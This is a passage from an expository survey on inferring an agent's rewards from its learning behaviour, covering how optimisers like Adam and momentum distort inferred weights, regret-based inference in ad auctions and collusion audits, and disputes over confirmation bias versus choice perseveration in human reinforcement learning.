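Here B is the number of episodes in a bundle, T is the number of moves in an episode, |Π| is the number of policies she might have, and ε is the most that her action probabilities can change from one episode to the next. The bound holds with probability at least (1 − δ)². A larger bundle reduces the middle term by providing more data, but increases the other two by mixing policies that differ more. The experiments used B = 15 and γ = 0.999. With those values, the first term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible error, unless ε is below about 0.00002. The support for the method therefore comes almost entirely from the experiments rather than the theorem.

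The learner in those experiments crossed a grid of 49 squares to reach a corner worth 20, and was penalized between 2 and 5 for each other square. Sivakumar and colleagues watched 5,000 episodes, inferred the rewards, and trained a new policy on them. The new policy earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the learner's own. To infer the rewards, the researchers used a network of the same shape as the learner's, with 16 hidden units. Results were just as good with 8 or 24 units, but the average fell to 46.9 with 32 units, to 52.2 with three layers instead of two, and to 54.9 with five layers. The first 750 episodes were enough to infer the rough shape of the reward. The estimates varied most for squares the learner seldom visited.

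These scores are a lenient measure, because many different reward functions would send an agent along the same path to the corner. The learner always used REINFORCE with the step size that the observer assumed, so the experiments test wrong guesses about the learner's network but not about its learning rule.

### When the optimiser is wrong

Few modern systems take plain gradient steps. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, derive the common alternatives from a single trade-off, in which a learner wants better performance but pays a cost for changing her parameters. For one small step Δθ and a gradient g, she maximises

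gᵀΔθ − ΔθᵀGΔθ / (2α)

where the matrix G gives the cost of each change. The best step is αG⁻¹g. If all changes cost the same, this is ordinary gradient ascent. If some parameters cost more to change than others, it is the *natural gradient*. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature of the reward. Vastola and colleagues also show that a learner who plans many steps ahead acquires momentum, and that one who has to infer the curvature as she goes ends up with something like Adam, a very widely used optimiser.

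Write P for G⁻¹. The learner moves by αPJω, but the observer assumes αJω. Least squares on one update then gives

ω̂ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ(αPJω) / α = (JᵀJ)⁻¹JᵀPJω

If P is the identity matrix, this reduces to ω. To see what happens otherwise, imagine a machine with two dials. Each unit on the first dial produces one more apple, and each unit on the second produces one more banana, so J is the identity matrix. The weights are what an apple and a banana are worth to the learner.

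| How she updates | True weights | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the gradient, with three times the assumed step size | (1, 2) | (3, 6) |
| Turns the banana dial four times as readily, P = diag(1, 4) | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| The same | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Turns each dial a fixed amount in the better direction | (1, 10) | (1, 1) |

A wrong step size preserves the signs, order and ratios of the weights. If the learner turns some dials more readily than others, the signs are preserved but the order can be reversed, as it is for the learner who prefers apples three to one. A learner who uses only the sign of each gradient component reveals what she likes and dislikes, but not how much. An assistant that relied on the last row would give her two apples rather than one banana, although the banana is worth five times as much to her. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs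 of the components, because Adam divides each component by its own recent size.

Newton's method can hide the same information. Suppose the learner wants a dial's position, θ, to be 1, and its loss is ½ω(θ − 1)². Newton's method moves the dial from 0 to 1 in one step whatever the value of ω, so ω can't be inferred from that step.

The observer gets the signs right in the table only because each dial controls a single fruit. Suppose the first dial instead produces an apple and a banana together, while the second still produces a banana. Someone who values both fruits at 1 now has a gradient of (2, 1). If she turns the second dial four times as readily as the first, she moves by (2, 4). The observer concludes from the second dial that a banana is worth 4 to her and from the first that an apple and a banana together are worth 2, so he infers that an apple is worth −2.

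These weights fit her update perfectly, so he has no sign of the mistake. A third dial that produced only apples would reveal it. She would turn that dial by 1, which contradicts the apple's value of −2, and the least-squares weights would become (0, 3), which fit none of the three turns. An observer who sees more parameters than there are weights can therefore check his assumed rule by measuring how badly the best weights fit.

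The size of the error depends on how much the effects of different parameters overlap. For any number c,

‖ω̂ − cω‖ ≤ κ × ‖P − cI‖ × ‖ω‖

where I is the identity matrix and κ is the ratio of J's largest singular value to its smallest. The part of P that treats all parameters alike only rescales the weights, and κ limits how much the rest can be magnified. It is 1 for the original machine and 2.6 for the altered one.

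A weaker guarantee holds whenever P is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are positive:

(Jω̂)ᵀ(Jω) = (Jω)ᵀP(Jω) > 0

A small gradient step on the inferred reward, starting from the learner's current policy, therefore also raises her true reward. An assistant using the weights (−2, 4) would still help her somewhat if it nudged her own dials, but on a different machine it would throw her apples away.

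Momentum can reverse the sign of an inferred weight even with a single parameter. Suppose again that the learner wants a dial at 1, with ω = 1 and α = 0.5, and that she adds 0.9 of her last move to each new one. From 0 she moves by 0.5 and then by 0.7, which takes her past the target to 1.2. Momentum then carries her a further 0.53. An observer who reads that last move as a gradient step infers a weight of −5.3, as if she wanted to get away from 1. If he combines all three moves by least squares, he gets 1.15, close to the true weight of 1. More updates help here because the error changes from move to move, but they don't help with the learner at the original machine who always turns one dial too readily, because that error is the same every time.

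PPO normally makes its updates with Adam, so the learners in the robot experiments did not follow the plain gradient. Ramponi and colleagues still succeeded with Hopper, which suggests that departing from the plain gradient need not prevent successful inference when there are only two weights to find.

### Learners with unknown optimisers

Recent work has relaxed assumptions about the reward more than assumptions about the optimiser. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, considers an observer who wants to know what an adversary's radar is optimising. He watches many learners start from random settings and follow noisy gradients, and he moves a point of his own through the same space of settings. At each step, the point moves in the direction a learner has just moved, plus some random noise. The farther the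 point is from the learner, the less her move affects it. In the long run, the point visits each setting θ with probability proportional to exp(cR(θ)), where R(θ) is the expected reward at that setting. The observer can therefore recover the whole function from the logarithm of the visiting frequencies, without a list of features. The constant c depends on the learners' step size, so an observer who doesn't know the step size recovers R only up to a positive factor.

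This procedure is slow in regions that learners rarely visit. In *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), Krishnamurthy and Snow replaced the distance weighting with a formula for the gradient at a point that no learner passed through. Their learners still follow the gradient plus random noise of a known form.

A different optimiser would distort both reconstructions, but it might also be detectable. In the gradient of any smooth function, the first component changes with the second parameter at the same rate as the second component changes with the first parameter. If learners exaggerate the second component fourfold, the two rates differ wherever the parameters interact, and an observer could test for that difference.

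The observer could also measure P directly. Schwarzer and colleagues trained their network on tasks with known rewards to learn how behaviour reflects goals, and he could do the same with updates. Suppose the woman at the altered machine first practises with tokens he knows are worth 1 each. She turns the dials by 2 and 4 where the gradient is (2, 1), so he can work out that P is diag(1, 4) and correct for it when she moves on to fruit. The correction works only if P is diagonal and stays the same from one task to the next. Under Adam, P depends on the gradients the learner has met so far, which depend on her goal.

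Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, without specifying her update rule. In general, this is enough to recover the action she prefers in each state, but nothing more about her rewards.

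## Assuming only that the agent learns well

Very different learning rules can share a property, and an observer who relies only on that property doesn't need to know which rule the agent follows. Researchers have studied low regret the most. An agent's *regret* over a period is the gap between the reward she got and the reward she would have got by taking the best single action every time. A *no-regret learner* is one whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

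Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes several rules with this property. Under *exponential weights*, the agent increases the weight of each action according to its latest payoff, and chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights. Under *perturbed follow-the-leader*, she gives each action a random head start and then takes whichever has the highest total so far. If she sees what every action would have paid, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, her expected average regret under exponential weights after n rounds with k actions is at most

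2 × √( ln k / n )

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.017. The second rule has a similar guarantee.

Someone who makes the best choice from the start also has no regret, so the assumption covers experts as well as many kinds of learner. It doesn't cover a learner who takes the action with the highest total without the random head start, because she can do very badly. In one of Hartline's examples, the payoffs alternate so that she always picks the wrong action and earns nothing, although sticking to either action would have earned a payoff about half the time.

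### What a click is worth

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used low regret to estimate what advertisers want. The advertisers bid for places beside search results and pay only when somebody clicks. The search company sees the bids but not v, the value of a click to the advertiser. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that an advertiser's regret is at most some number ε. Earlier methods assumed that the bidders had settled into an equilibrium, in which each makes the best response to the others.

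For any fixed bid b′, let ΔP(b′) be the number of extra clicks she would have received by bidding b′ all along, and ΔC(b′) the extra cost. Her regret is at most ε if, for every b′,

v × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε

The observer doesn't know ε either, so the result is a set of pairs (v, ε), which Nekipelov and colleagues call the *rationalizable set*.

Suppose that an advertiser can make three bids, and that the other bidders behave the same way every day:

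| Bid | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | $1 |
| Medium | 6 | $7 |
| High | 8 | $15 |

She bids low for the first quarter of the period and medium for the rest, so she averages 5 clicks and $5.50 a day. Each alternative limits what a click can be worth to her:

- Always bidding low would have brought 3 fewer clicks and saved $4.50, so v ≥ 1.5 − ε/3.
- Always bidding medium would have brought 1 more click for $1.50 more, so v ≤ 1.5 + ε.
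- Always bidding high would have brought 3 more clicks for $9.50 more, so v ≤ 3.17 + ε/3.

| Regret allowed per day | Possible value of a click |
|---|---|
| $0 | $1.50 |
| $0.50 | $1.33 to $2.00 |
| $1 | $1.17 to $2.50 |
| $3 | $0.50 to $4.17 |

She can have zero regret only if a click is worth exactly $1.50, which makes the low and medium bids equally profitable. If a click is worth $2.50, she lost an average of $1 a day by bidding too low at first.

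When they need a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value that minimises her regret as a share of the best profit she could have made, which here is $1.50. At that value she would hardly care which of the two bids she makes, which would explain her early low bids, but she may have bid low because she was still learning. If the observer leaves out the first quarter, every value from $1.50 to $4 fits with no regret. Real auctions allow many more bids, which narrows such ranges.

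The method needs no learning rule, but it needs a lot of other information. The search company can calculate ΔP and ΔC because it runs the auctions and knows everyone's bids, so only one number is unknown.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers on Bing who changed their bids often. The advertisers typically bid about 60% of the estimated value of a click. About 30% of an advertiser's listings fitted the assumption with almost no regret. For the rest, the estimated regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% of the best attainable profit, which the researchers took as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on those listings. The researchers couldn't check the estimates because they didn't know what a click was worth to any of the advertisers.

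### A test with known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check inferred values against the real ones because they had assigned the real ones themselves. In their experiment, 120 people played advertisers in a simulated market, in 24 sessions of five players each. Each session ran one auction per second for 25 minutes, 1,500 in total. The researchers randomly assigned each player in a group a different value per click, from 21 to 45 coins. Half of the groups were told their values, and the others had to work them out from their earnings.

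The players never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, but their regret fell. Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each session as a learning phase, and estimated each player's value as the one that gave the least regret over the remaining 750 auctions.

They tested two payment rules. Under the first, VCG, a player's best bid is always her true value, so the standard method takes her average bid as her value. Under the second, the generalized second-price rule, a player pays the next-highest bid, and her best bid depends on the other players' bids. Economists have two standard methods for this case. One assumes that each player responds as well as possible to the range of bids she faces, and the other assumes that all the players have reached a particular equilibrium. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, as a percentage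 of the true value.

| Method | VCG | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Least regret | 23.37% | 25.51% |
| Average bid | 23.38% | – |
| Best response | – | 28.94% |
| Equilibrium | – | 30.60% |

The regret method did at least as well as the other two methods while assuming less. It did better than the equilibrium method by a statistically significant margin, but its advantage over the best-response method was not significant. According to Hartline, Noti and Syrgkanis later found that a regret-based method also predicted bidders' behaviour better than classical methods after a change such as a different supply of advertising space.

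An error of about a quarter is still large, and most of it came from the players with low values. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest lost more than half. The low-value players bid too much, apparently because they kept trying to win good positions that were not worth the price to them. The players' values were random, so their education or character cannot explain the difference. In the second-price auctions, the regret method's estimate of the lowest value averaged 137% of the true value.

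These players still had high regret in the second half of the session, so high regret does not always mean that a player is new to the task. Even the weak assumption that the agent learns well was wrong for them, and an observer who knew only their bids would consistently overestimate what clicks were worth to them.

Combining estimates helped a little. In the VCG auctions, averaging the regret estimate with the average bid was significantly better than using the regret estimate alone, but the error was still 21.73%. Nisan and Noti also replaced the least-regret value with an average of all possible values, weighted towards those with less regret. This significantly reduced the error and, unlike a correction for the known bias of low-value players, needs no information about the true values.

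### Preferences without prices

An observer at the lever machine knows much less than a search company. He sees which lever the learner pulls, but not what she earns or what another lever would have earned her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked in May 2026 how much such an observer can infer from the learner's low regret. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that her total regret after T steps is at most f(T), where f(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows.

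The observer can find a good action by a very simple method. At each step, he predicts a reward of 1 for the action she has just taken and 0 for every other. Someone who followed his predictions would copy her with a delay of one step. That person would lose at most 1 on the first step, when the observer has nothing to go on, and no more than the learner loses after that. The total loss is therefore at most

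1 + f(T)

If her total regret over 10,000 pulls is at most 100, a follower loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per pull. To give a single answer at the end, the observer can choose the lever she pulled most. With two levers, she pulled it at least 5,000 times, so it is at most 100 / 5,000, or 0.02 per pull, worse than the best lever.

With several states, the observer can copy the learner's latest action in each state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound of |S| + f(T) for this strategy, where |S| is the number of states, but the bound fails when a mistake is permanent. Suppose the first action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever or to one that gives no reward. The observer must make his first prediction before seeing any behaviour. If he guesses wrong, someone who follows his predictions loses 1 at every later step, even if the learner chose correctly.

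The observer can't recover the rest of her rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who takes the same action every time. If she always pulls the first of two levers, she may value them at (1, 0) or at (0.5, 0.5). Her regret is zero and her behaviour is the same in both cases. These two reward functions are 0.71 apart in Euclidean distance, so whatever the observer predicts, he is at least 0.35 away from one of them. Since this is true at every step, his total error grows in proportion to T.

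A learner who sticks to one action from the start was either lucky or had nothing to learn. But the same problem arises with learners who explore, such as the one Guo and colleagues describe, whose exploration ignores the payouts.

Changing prices can make up for some of the information the observer lacks. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner who pays a publicly known cost for each pull, which varies from round to round. If she pulls lever A when it costs 0.8 more than lever B, but switches to B when the difference is 1.4, then A is worth between 0.8 and 1.4 more to her, unless she has made a mistake. The observer keeps every combination of values that fits her choices and her regret limit, and picks the lever that is best under the largest share of them. Whenever she picks a different lever, her choice rules out some of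 the combinations.

Alaei and colleagues prove that with k levers the observer's total regret grows no faster than

k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × log T

He never sees a reward, yet his average regret also shrinks to zero if hers is low enough. The bound is loose, however. With two levers, 10,000 rounds and f(T) = 100, it comes to about 1.5 per round, although no lever is worth more than 1.

### Learners who keep making mistakes

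Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a stronger result for a learner who follows Boltzmann choice with a fixed β. They assume that her reward estimates R̂_t approach the true rewards R\*, without saying how she revises them:

Σ_t max over a of |R̂_t(a) − R\*(a)| ≤ f(T)

The observer counts how often she has taken each action and treats these frequencies p_t(a) as the choices of someone who has finished learning. Inverting the Boltzmann formula gives

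R_t(a) = (1/β) × [ ln p_t(a) − average over b of ln p_t(b) ]

plus a constant that he can't infer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that the observer knows what the rewards add up to.

For the apple lover, the levers are worth 0.6 and −0.6, which add up to zero. If β = 2 and she pulls lever A in 80 of her first 100 pulls, the observer estimates the levers at 0.35 and −0.35. These estimates are too close to zero because the count includes her early, nearly random pulls. If she has pulled lever A 900 times out of 1,000, the estimates are 0.55 and −0.55. The early pulls stay in the count, but their share of it keeps shrinking.

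The error at step t is at most

(1/κ_t) × [ (2/β) × √( 2 ln(2|A|(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1) ) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1) ]

for every step up to T once she has tried each action, with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term inside the brackets is the observer's sampling error, and the second comes from the learner's own mistaken estimates. |A| is the number of actions. κ_t is the probability of the rarest action, either in her record so far or in the policy she is approaching, whichever is smaller. If f(t) = √t and κ_t doesn't shrink, both terms disappear in the long run, and the first is the slower of the two.

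The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. For the apple lover, κ is about 0.08. With δ = 0.05 and f(t) = √t, the limit after 10,000 pulls is 0.75, which is more than either lever is worth. After a million pulls, it is 0.08. The guarantee takes even longer to become useful with a more careful learner, because that learner takes its rarest action less often. At β = 10, the apple lover would eventually pull lever B only about six times in a million pulls.

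The observer learns the size of the apple lover's preferences from her mistakes, so she has to keep making them. At β = 2, she pulls the wrong lever 8% of the time even when she knows its value perfectly, and she keeps losing an average of 0.1 per pull. She is therefore not a no-regret learner. The stronger result applies to a different kind of agent from the weaker result, so an observer who doesn't know which kind he is watching can't use the stronger result to add detail to the weaker.

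Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can do better if the observer's score is the total KL divergence between the Boltzmann policies that the predicted and true rewards imply. For a single state, they expect a total error of order

β × √( |A| × T )

This would not depend on how rare the rarest action is. They expect a similar result for several states, where the total would also grow with the number of states. Both results remain open, but either would also limit the loss from following the predicted best action.

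### Keeping every reward that fits

When the evidence fits more than one reward function, an observer can keep them all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several demonstrators with fixed policies, none of whom needs to be good at the task. For each demonstrator, the observer states a limit on how much reward that demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The *feasible set* contains every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can remove reward functions from the set but never adds any.

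An observer could treat the stages of one learner as separate demonstrators. Let D be how much more lever A is worth to her than lever B, which is 1.2 for the apple lover. Early on, she pulls A 60% of the time, and the observer states that she loses at most 0.6 per pull on average. She loses 0.4 × D if D is positive and 0.6 times its size if D is negative, so D must lie between −1 and 1.5. Later, she pulls A 90% of the time and the stated limit is 0.18, so D must lie between −0.2 and 1.8. Only values between −0.2 and 1.5 satisfy both limits. The later stage therefore rules out a strong preference for B. A very strong preference for A is also ruled out, because pulling B 40% of the time early on would then have lost her more than 0.6 per pull.

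The conclusion depends on the limits being correct. If the observer had stated an early limit of 0.4, he would have wrongly concluded that D is at most 1, and he could not have detected the error from the data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them gradually, while checking how well the inferred rewards perform.

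The feasible set also always includes a reward function that rewards everything equally, since nobody can do badly under it. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor policy, such as acting at random. In the lever example, they would pick D = 1.5, at the edge of the range.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set can lead to the right policy even if no demonstrator comes close to it, provided that every seriously wrong reward function is ruled out by some demonstrator's limit. They tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. They measured how much the truly best policy appears to lose under the inferred rewards. This loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A rival method, which used a Boltzmann-like model to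 fit a single reward function to all the demonstrations, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. It gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, including their shared mistake of walking past portals. Some of its failure may come from using the same β for every demonstrator.

In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and the others wrongly. The model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The rival method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

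### Acting on a set of rewards

An assistant that pulls a lever for this learner must choose knowing only that D is between −0.2 and 1.5. One cautious rule is to minimize the largest possible expected loss. If the assistant pulls lever A with probability q, its expected loss is at most 1.5 × (1 − q) if A is better and at most 0.2 × q if B is better. The larger of these two limits is smallest when they are equal, which happens at q of about 0.88, where both are about 0.18.

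Another rule, from Syed and Schapire (2007), whose work Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite, chooses the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the demonstrator, who here is the learner. Copying her guarantees an improvement of zero, so the best guarantee can never be negative. In this example, moving away from her 90% in either direction would make things worse for some value of D in the range, so the assistant copies her. The rule of Alaei and colleagues would have it pull lever A every time, because A is better for 88% of the range.

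| Rule | Share of pulls on A | Largest possible loss per pull | Loss if D is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case loss | 88% | 0.176 | 0.141 |
| Largest guaranteed improvement on the learner | 90% | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Best for most of the range | 100% | 0.200 | 0 |

The apple lover loses 0.141 per pull from guarding against the worst member of the set, a preference she doesn't have. This protection is more useful when the range is wide and includes strong preferences in both directions. With no evidence, the range is symmetrical and the first rule amounts to tossing a coin. The third rule avoids this caution by treating equal parts of the range as equally important, which is close to assuming they are equally probable.

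### Auditing sellers whose costs are unknown

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses low regret to test whether sellers' pricing algorithms are competing. A competitive seller charges the most profitable price given what the others charge. A seller who keeps prices high in step with a rival gives up the profit from undercutting, which counts as regret.

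The test uses a stricter form of regret, which measures how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each of her prices with another, for example by charging $4 whenever she charged $6. Hartline and colleagues need this version because two sellers can both have vanishing ordinary regret while charging above competitive prices in a constant fraction of rounds.

The auditor doesn't know how much the seller would have sold at prices she never tried, so he assumes the sales that make her regret highest. If he also doesn't know her costs, he does the opposite and passes her if at least one plausible cost would make her regret low.

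Suppose a seller charges $6 and sells 4 items a day, and would have sold 8 at $4. If an item costs her $1, she earns $20 a day and could have earned $24, so she should fail the audit. If it costs $3, she earns $12 and would have earned only $8 at the lower price, so she has no regret. She passes if the auditor considers a cost of $2 or more plausible.

Hartline and colleagues found this problem in simulations where sellers' Q-learning algorithms had the correct costs but still settled on prices above the competitive level. The audit detected high regret when the auditor knew the costs within a narrow range, but not when the range extended far above the true costs. Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in a given market, and suggest that pricing software could be required to record the costs sellers enter.

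## Fitting learning models to people's choices

An auditor who doesn't know a seller's costs may be unable to tell whether she is learning well. Psychologists avoid this problem by telling participants to earn points. They then treat the goal as known and infer the learning rule from the participants' choices. Even with a record of every choice and reward, psychologists disagree about the rule, and some of their disagreements affect what an observer would conclude about people's preferences.

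### The standard model

In a typical experiment, a participant chooses between two symbols on a screen a few hundred times, and wins or loses points after each choice. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, start from a model in which she moves her estimate for the chosen symbol towards the outcome r:

Q_c ← Q_c + α (r − Q_c)

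The difference r − Q_c is the *prediction error*, and α is the learning rate. The newcomer at the lever machine followed this rule with α = 0.5. If Q_u is her estimate for the other symbol, Boltzmann choice then gives the probability that she picks the same symbol again:

P(repeat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_c − Q_u)))

As in Giles and Chan's procedure, researchers simulate her estimates choice by choice to get the likelihood of the whole record. But they vary α and β instead of the goal, and look for the values that make the likelihood highest, usually for each participant separately.

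Researchers can't separate the size of the rewards from β using a participant's choices, so they fix the value of a point, and any difference in how much participants want the points shows up as a difference in β.

### Good news or repetition

People often repeat a choice more than its past outcomes would justify. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) describes two explanations. People may learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones, or they may tend to repeat earlier choices regardless of how those turned out.

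Researchers model the first explanation with two learning rates, α⁺ for outcomes that are better than expected and α⁻ for those that are worse. Palminteri and Lebreton argue in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* that α⁺ is generally higher across tasks and species. In some experiments, participants also see what the other symbol would have paid. The pattern reverses for this rejected symbol, with bad news having more effect than good news. Researchers call this a *confirmation bias* because people learn most from outcomes that support their choice.

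For the second explanation, the model keeps a *choice trace* C for each symbol. After each choice, the trace moves a fraction τ of the way towards 1 if she chose that symbol, or towards 0 if she didn't. The model adds φ(C_c − C_u) to β(Q_c − Q_u) in the formula for P(repeat), so a positive φ makes her more likely to repeat recent choices.

According to Sugawara and Katahira, Katahira showed in 2018 that a model without the choice trace can mistake repetition for unequal learning rates. A single choice is enough to show why. Suppose that all estimates and traces start at 0, and that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A person with one learning rate and a tendency to repeat then has these log odds of making the same choice again:

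- after a win: βα + φτ
- after a loss: −βα + φτ

A model with two learning rates and no choice trace gives βα⁺ and −βα⁻. The two models therefore agree exactly if

α⁺ = α + φτ/β and α⁻ = α − φτ/β

For example, with α = 0.5, β = 2, φ = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, she repeats her choice 80% of the time after a win and 35% of the time after a loss. An observer who leaves out repetition infers learning rates of 0.7 for wins and 0.3 for losses, and concludes that good news affects her more than twice as much as bad news.

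Later choices can separate the two explanations, but only slowly. If she has chosen the same symbol twice, the probability that she chooses it a third time is:

| First outcome, second outcome | Tends to repeat | Learns more from good news |
|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 89% | 86% |
| Loss, win | 75% | 77% |
| Win, loss | 52% | 59% |
| Loss, loss | 29% | 27% |

The models differ most after a win and then a loss. Even an observer who knew all the parameters would need to see that case about 300 times, on average, for the evidence to favour the right model by twenty to one.

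A third explanation concerns what she values. In this example τ equals α, so the estimate and the trace can be combined into one quantity, Z = Q + (φ/β)C. For the symbol she chooses, the two updates add up to

Z ← Z + α (r + φ/β − Z)

This is the standard learning rule with φ/β added to every outcome. As long as she stays with one symbol, she behaves exactly like someone who has no tendency to repeat but values a win at 1.4 and a loss at −0.6. If her estimate for the unchosen symbol also fades towards zero at the rate α, an observer can't tell the two apart, however many choices he sees. Psychologists exclude the explanation based on different values by deciding in advance what a win and a loss are worth, which an observer trying to infer her goal can't do.

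### The evidence so far

Sugawara and Katahira first tested the models on simulated people. When the simulated people had equal learning rates and a tendency to repeat choices, fitting the model with two learning rates wrongly showed a bias towards good news. When they had unequal learning rates and no tendency to repeat choices, fitting a model with only a choice trace wrongly showed such a tendency. Fitting a hybrid model with both features revealed the correct cause in each case.

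They then ran an online experiment with 143 people. Fitting the model with two learning rates showed a clear bias towards good news, and fitting the hybrid model showed none. Part of the bias remained if the choice trace included only the most recent choice (τ = 1), and it disappeared only when earlier choices counted too. An earlier study by Palminteri and colleagues, with 20 people in each of two experiments, had considered repetition of only the latest choice. When Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed its data with the hybrid model, the bias disappeared for participants' own outcomes, but a weak confirmation bias remained when participants saw both outcomes. In another older dataset, 16 people had learned more from bad news than from good, and this result held when they reanalysed it.

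Palminteri replied with a larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which covered 363 people in nine experiments. Adding a gradual choice trace made the confirmation bias significantly smaller, but it was still significant overall and in most of the experiments.

The reply depends on the hybrid model separating the two causes correctly, and Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) showed in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* that it often doesn't. They fitted a model with equal learning rates and a choice trace to participants' choices in ten experiments, then used the fitted parameters to simulate new participants. Because the learning rates were equal, the simulated participants had no learning bias, but fitting the hybrid model to their choices produced one in nearly all of the simulated experiments.

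The false bias comes from a lack of data. With maximum likelihood, it disappeared in one common design only after about 7,000 choices per person, but most of these experiments have 200 to 400. Earlier studies had also assumed during fitting that φ was probably close to zero. This made the estimates of φ too low, so the learning rates had to account for the remaining repetition. With that assumption, Vidal-Perez and colleagues estimate that removing the false bias would take about 100,000 choices.

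They therefore proposed a stricter test, in which the bias in the real data must be larger than the false bias in the simulated data. Five of the ten experiments passed with the bias measured as α⁺ − α⁻, and four passed with that difference divided by α⁺ + α⁻. Only three passed on both measures. Across all ten together, the bias was still clearly larger than repetition alone would produce.

Like repetition, learning that slows with experience can produce a false bias. A person who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule learns less from each new outcome as she gains experience. If she starts by treating all winning probabilities as equally likely, her first outcome moves her estimate a third of the way towards that outcome, the next a quarter and the next a fifth. She gives wins and losses the same weight, but once she prefers a symbol, a loss does little to change her mind. *Bias or Optimality?*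 (Godara, 2025) found that fitting the model with two learning rates to such a learner's choices produces apparent positivity and confirmation biases. A reply, *Genuine Learning Biases Persist After Accounting for Temporally Decreasing Learning Rates*, reanalysed six datasets and found that the biases remained when the model allowed learning to slow.

Experiments that change the task could provide better evidence than further reanalysis. In *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, Chambon and colleagues made participants take some actions they had not chosen, and found the bias only for free choices. This result fits a confirmation bias, but it would also fit repetition if people tend to repeat only what they chose themselves.

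Vidal-Perez and colleagues designed a task to separate confirmation bias from a tendency to repeat choices. Participants learn about four options, two with a high average payout and two with a low one. In each pair, one option's payout varies more than the other's. Participants see the outcomes of all the options, then choose between options with the same average, without feedback. Someone with a confirmation bias usually chose the good options and rejected the bad ones while learning, so she gives too much weight to the best results of the good options and the worst results of the bad ones. She therefore prefers the more variable of the good options and the less variable of the bad ones. Someone who only tends to repeat choices has no preference, and someone who likes risk prefers the more variable option in both pairs. Vidal-Perez and colleagues have so far tested the design only in simulations.

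The evidence supports a real but smaller bias towards confirming outcomes, at least in some tasks, but it doesn't justify estimating that bias from one person's few hundred choices. Vidal-Perez and colleagues warn that this affects claims about mental illness. For example, some researchers have reported that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learn less from bad outcomes, but the hybrid model could produce the same result if those patients simply repeat their choices more.

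### Memory and habit

Both sides of the dispute assume that people gradually learn the value of each option from its rewards. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questions that assumption with data from 594 people in seven datasets. In the main version of the task, participants learned which of three keys to press for each of several pictures, and the feedback was always accurate. The number of pictures varied from two to six. People can remember the right keys for two or three pictures but forget some when there are six, which should make any slower learning process easier to see.

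Collins looked at which mistakes people made. Suppose key 2 is correct for a picture of a cat, and someone has already pressed key 1 twice without success. If she learns from rewards, her next mistake is more likely to be key 3 than key 1, because key 1 has already failed. Participants avoided their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures, but in four of the five datasets with up to six pictures, they no longer did so when there were six. In two datasets, most late mistakes with many pictures repeated earlier ones.

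No combination of working memory and reward learning that Collins tried reproduced this pattern. The best-fitting model combined working memory with a habit, which strengthens the link between a picture and a key every time the person presses that key, whether the answer is right or wrong. A person with only this habit would never learn the task. But working memory leads her to press the right keys more often, so the habit mostly strengthens good choices. In simulations of a simple two-lever task, the combination looked much like ordinary reward learning.

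In the equations, the habit is a Q-learner for which "incorrect" has the same value as "correct". Her behaviour with two pictures shows that she minds being wrong, but an observer who assumed that all her behaviour came from reward learning could infer that she doesn't.

Collins doesn't rule out reward learning. A model with working memory, habit and reward learning fitted worse once she allowed for its extra parameters, but it could also reproduce the pattern of mistakes. Reward learning may matter more in other tasks, although a version of the task with unreliable feedback gave similar results for 34 people.

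### Checking a fitted model

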